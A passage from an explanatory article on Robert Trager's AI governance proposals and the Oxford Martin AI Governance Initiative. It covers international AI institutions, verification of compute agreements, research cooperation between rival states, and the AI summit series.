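|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
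| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Slow standard-setting; persuading countries to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous capabilities; lack of skills and infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power for safety research | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Getting access to leading models; drawing researchers away from AI companies |

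These institutions could coexist. A scientific commission could advise a standards body, and countries that joined the standards body could be rewarded with access to shared AI. The paper is more cautious than the August proposal about whether such institutions would work. Ho and colleagues could not say what kind of institution would be legitimate and effective and still attract the countries that matter most.

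*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Trager co-wrote, examines the narrower question of which rules need to be international. It judges nine policy areas by four tests: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape regulation by moving to laxer countries, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether systems need to work together. It finds strong benefits from international rules on overseeing companies that rent out computing power, tracing the origin of content, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and managing risk. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of data, the distribution of chips and the reduction of bias.

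This is a little hard to reconcile with the 2023 proposal, which used chip exports as leverage and listed algorithmic bias among the harms it could reduce. It also suggests a more modest starting point. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Trager called for AI developers and computing providers to report internationally, so that governments could detect attempts to avoid domestic rules, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024).

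### Objections and replies

A great power might refuse to join the IAIO. Trager and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council disagree more about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons, and they suggest that the IAIO might work better outside the UN. They would reserve seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. A few countries could also start without the rest. Trager, Kreps and Harack expect the founders' trade rules to draw others in, as they write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal.

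Trade pressure might work against a small country, but it is weakest against China and the United States, the two countries whose participation matters most. If China stayed out, the founders would have to ban imports from any factory in the world that used a Chinese model, and their own businesses would fight the ban. If the United States stayed out, the founders would cut themselves off from many of the best systems.

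The proposal answers the fear of spying better, because national regulators would inspect their own companies and foreign inspectors would not need to see how a leading model works. But setting the standards can require secret knowledge. If a company finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold based on computing power becomes too lax, and the IAIO may not know. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings like those the IAEA receives from intelligence services, and concede that some states will still withhold information.

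Leaving out military AI is realistic, since governments do the same in their own laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act exempts systems made solely for defence or national security, that similar exemptions exist elsewhere, and that governments often do not publish their military rules. The 2023 paper replies that civilian rules can indirectly make military systems safer, because armies use civilian technology. This helps with accidents caused by unreliable systems, but not if a government moves a dangerous project under military control to escape the rules. Judging by the race models, a hostile rival would be tempted to do that.

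The problem for poorer countries is cost. The IAIO would offer to monitor companies on a government's behalf and help it write rules. There is a precedent in Kyrgyzstan, where experts from four countries helped to correct safety failings after an ICAO audit in 2016. This help would do more to reduce the expense than to correct the imbalance of power. Countries with little AI industry would have some seats on the board, but the standards would depend on outside expertise. Trager and his eleven co-authors, two of whom worked for Microsoft, say this expertise exists largely in a small number of private organisations.

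Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that only a network of many institutions, rather than a single body, can keep up with the pace of AI, and that governments should expand that network instead of consolidating it. The IAIO is less centralised than this criticism implies, because countries could choose how to meet the standards and smaller groups could set stricter ones, though it would still need one agreed list of which countries had passed. Rival proposals go further towards central control, such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which also considers an AI equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

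### Where the proposal stands

In 2023 Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of the system within six months of a global summit. Britain held the summit that November, but by December 2026 there was no IAIO and no agreed list of certified countries. Parts of the system exist separately. Many countries have rules for general-purpose AI, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. But those restrictions depend on who the buyer is, not on how well its government regulates AI. The controls of October 2022, for example, were aimed at China, which could not escape them by adopting better safety laws.

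The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This nearly reversed the order Trager proposed, since the two great powers began with each other and with a military question. Their agreement did not provide for certifying either country's rules.

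## What has the Oxford initiative done under his co-direction?

The Oxford Martin School, which runs research programmes on global problems, announced the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) in September 2023, two months before Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park. In *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023), the school said AIGI would anticipate AI's risks and help decision-makers write national and international rules. Trager leads it with Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning who appears in older documents as Michael Osborne. The initiative describes Trager's fields as international relations and the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and Osborne's as machine learning, but says less about their duties. Fazl Barez, a safety researcher who joined in early 2025, is now technical director.

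The technical side matters to Trager's work because rules about dangerous AI depend on reliable tests for danger. Osborne and Barez (2026) argue in *Flying blind into the AI age* that researchers urgently need better ways to measure the safety of advanced systems, and that nobody can tell with current methods whether AI is slipping out of human control.

### Money and students

In March 2025 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years to create a technical AI governance programme within AIGI. The money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Good Ventures' public record of the grant, *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, lists it under potential risks from advanced AI.

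Technical AI governance is the study of the tools governments need to apply rules to AI, such as ways to measure the computing power a company has used or confirm which model it is running. Students take a DPhil, Oxford's doctorate, in engineering or computer science. According to *Why TAIG*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), each has one supervisor from those departments and another from governance, policy or law. AIGI planned to support four to eight students a year, and seven started in autumn 2025. The university advertised another studentship for October 2026, with Osborne and Trager as joint supervisors.

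A DPhil usually takes three or four years, so it is too early to judge the programme by its graduates. But doctoral students already lead some of AIGI's most ambitious research. Ben Harack, for example, led the initiative's report on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements.

### Checking what a rival computes

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which agreements states could verify without giving away their secrets. They reviewed the available techniques and matched them to five families of agreement. They made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold if the problem got harder: developers could train large models across many small data centres, algorithms might improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work.

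| Family | Example | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | Work towards a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
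| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The first three families resemble older agreements, such as those on civilian nuclear energy. Rules about computation are harder to verify because a data centre looks much the same from the outside no matter what it is computing.

Harack and colleagues propose a solution that starts with a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters that ties a state to a piece of data without revealing it. While a data centre trains or runs a model, its hardware produces commitments for the code and data involved. The state then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. A program there checks that the data match the commitments, so the state cannot substitute something harmless. It then runs the other side's secret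 tests and releases only the results.

Some leading chips already have security features, known as confidential computing, that can produce such commitments. The alternative is to install new devices in the network equipment that carries data. Harack and colleagues see less promise in adding new features to the chips themselves. That would take years and might need help from Nvidia and Huawei, and nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip might take only months to design, build and install. That estimate probably applies to a first version, because the report leaves open the cost of the network version and the time needed for large-scale installation. For rules on data centres in general, Harack and colleagues expect verification to take a few years, provided governments make a serious effort.

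The scheme can only check data centres that inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, states would need satellite images, intelligence and data on chips and electricity. The search becomes harder if, as the report assumes, a developer can train a large model at many small sites. The scheme also has the weakness that Osborne and Barez describe, since it can show that a test ran on the right model but not that the test measures danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a separate study that draws partly on expert interviews, likewise sets out major research problems that engineers have yet to solve.

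The verification report lists its 27 authors roughly in order of contribution. Trager is second, so he can take credit for a large part in it, but AIGI credits Harack with leading the work. The authors also state that none of them necessarily agrees with every claim, so the report is not a reliable guide to Trager's own view of any particular device.

### What rivals could research together

Governments would trust verification tools more if they had helped to build them, but joint research could also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research on four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or create an opening for sabotage. The comparison is based on the authors' judgement and historical cases.

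One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States told the Soviet Union how its permissive action links worked. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, so the field is less divided than the politics suggests.

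Bucknall and colleagues found two areas better suited to cooperation than the others:

- **Verification** can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory, aircraft carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The main danger is that one side builds in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying people to find faults would reduce that risk.
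- **Shared protocols**, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly write down what both sides already know. Here the danger is political, because countries use international standards to favour their own industries.

They judged shared infrastructure and model testing to be harder. A rival could use shared computing power for its own purposes or tamper with it. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and those methods can improve the model itself. For example, testers might tell a language model to think step by step, which also makes it better at many tasks.

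The differences within each area look almost as important as those between areas. Joint tests for biased answers would reveal little, whereas research on verifying hardware might require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips. The paper deliberately leaves out the benefits of each kind of research, so its safest topics may not be the most useful. Trager is listed last of 22 authors, a place that often goes to a senior researcher in engineering and computer science. The paper does not describe his part, and the two lead authors deserve most of the credit.

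AIGI has also brought rivals together in person. In 2024 it and Yale Law School hosted unofficial talks among representatives of American, British and Chinese technology companies, according to AIGI's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024). In July 2025 it helped run a workshop in Shanghai on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, with Tsinghua University among the hosts.

### Two tracks for the AI summits

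Trager's role is clearest in the work on the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists him as one of four primary authors and as the senior author. The memo has 30 authors, and again they do not necessarily all endorse every recommendation. It appeared in January 2025, a month before the third summit, in Paris. By then the first two summits had produced a declaration on the safety of advanced AI, an international scientific report, and promises from leading companies to publish safety plans.

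The memo warned that the summit series could lose its focus as hosts added subjects such as work and culture. It proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of the most advanced AI. Its members would be countries that met criteria such as having strong AI industries, expertise or regulation, and the leading companies would take part as members or observers. Track 2 would cover AI's public benefits and include a wider set of countries. Any political declaration would focus on Track 1.

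Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published a sequel, *One Year Later*, in July, with Trager third among 14 authors. Paris and New Delhi had held summits by then, and hosts had followed so little of the original advice that the sequel repeated most of it.

| | Proposal of January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Core group for advanced AI, wider group for public benefits | Wider participation, no two-track system |
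| Agenda | Plan for several years, set by a Track 1 committee | Each host decides |
| Secretariat | Small permanent team plus the host's staff | Ad hoc |
| Choice of host | Bids and a vote, two years ahead | Hosts announced through 2028 |
| Meetings | One summit a year, with technical meetings between | Roughly one summit a year; sequel still calls for technical meetings |

The early announcement of hosts is the closest match, but there is no evidence that the memo caused it, and Track 1 members did not choose the hosts by voting.

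The Paris summit exposed a problem that a second track would not have solved, because Track 1 would still have depended on the United States, whose government did not want to discuss that track's subject. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a leaked draft statement without firm commitments and a report that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk in it. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety".

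The New Delhi summit moved further from the memo's plan. In February 2026, 89 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration with seven themes, including skills, access to AI and trustworthy systems, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes the summit series as shifting from safety to action to impact, and welcomes the wider range of participants at the first summit held outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

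DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the declaration for having no means of accountability or enforcement. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* similarly criticises the lack of any way to track voluntary promises. These criticisms support one of the memo's less prominent ideas, that officials should meet between summits to check progress on earlier commitments, but they do not support limiting the main decisions to a core group.

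That part of the plan is the most disputed. The title of a Tech Policy Press article, *AI will affect everyone's future. Its governance can't belong to a few*, is close to a direct objection, and the article recommends linking national testing institutes with the UN's scientific panel. Under the memo's plan, Track 1 countries would set the agenda on advanced AI and choose the hosts, so most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration would probably have had little say in either. The leading companies would have had a place in Track 1, and two of the memo's authors worked for Google DeepMind.

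A small group might still reach an agreement that 89 countries could not. But countries outside it now have other forums. The UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China hopes to build alternative institutions. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in the second quarter of 2027.

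### Trager's public role and views

In his most recent public statement about AIGI, in January 2026, Trager described it in general terms as "shaping global dialogue on standards at the AI Summits and beyond" (Oxford Martin School, *Governing AI for the public good*, 2026). The school presented him as optimistic about global AI governance. He was more pointed about British policy in an article listed in Tech Monitor's *All articles by Professor Robert Trager*. He welcomed the government's plan for a market in AI assurance, in which firms would check AI systems for others, but argued that the plan should be bolder.

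He gave more detail in May 2024, when he spoke on two panels at the Seoul summit, one on safety and one on wider access to AI. He argued for international reporting because a developer could split the training of a large model among computing providers in different countries, so that no single regulator saw all of it. He acknowledged that customers would worry about confidentiality, and suggested that providers report only metadata (information about the computing job, not its contents) where possible. He also accepted that countries might need exceptions for national security. Those exceptions could exempt some of the most dangerous projects, much as his 2023 certification proposal left out military AI.

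Later that month he moderated AI Governance Day at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. AIGI had planned the day with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. In a podcast interview recorded on 4 June, *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?* (2024), he discussed AI's risks and possible solutions. By AIGI's count, he gave nearly 100 talks that year. He also contributed to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures and to expert groups at UNESCO and in UN networks.

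After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Trager praised Britain for "real leadership" and counted the new AI safety institutes among the summit's concrete results. His comments appeared in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, where another Oxford expert disagreed, arguing that a narrow focus on frontier AI ignored existing research and gave governments an excuse not to regulate harms that today's systems already cause. AIGI has since published work on digital rights and unequal access to AI agents, but its summit memo still prioritizes the most advanced systems.

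### How much influence has it had?

The Oxford Martin School claims that AIGI's research informs policy at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States. The best evidence is that people connected to AIGI took official roles. Marta Ziosi, an AIGI researcher, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). Two affiliates took posts at the European AI Office and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Trager held none of these roles. They gave AIGI's researchers a direct route into policy, but they do not show which rules changed because of AIGI's research.

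The school also claims that AIGI helped to set the agenda for the summit in India. In autumn 2025 AIGI held a closed meeting in New Delhi with two Indian research organisations, and India's technology ministry made it an official pre-summit event. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025) lists panels on safety, inclusion and work, and private meetings between Trager and senior officials, including the government's principal scientific adviser. This shows that AIGI had access to senior officials, but speakers at the meeting already knew that the summit would centre on "people, planet and progress", so at least its broad theme had been set before then.

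The evidence of influence at Westminster is weaker still. In July 2026 AIGI researchers told members of Parliament that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced AI. A Commons committee published a similar warning the next day, but it had almost certainly finished writing before the briefing. University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* notes how closely the two agree. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) has a passage on making the summit series more formal, but this is also weak evidence because AIGI worked on that report.
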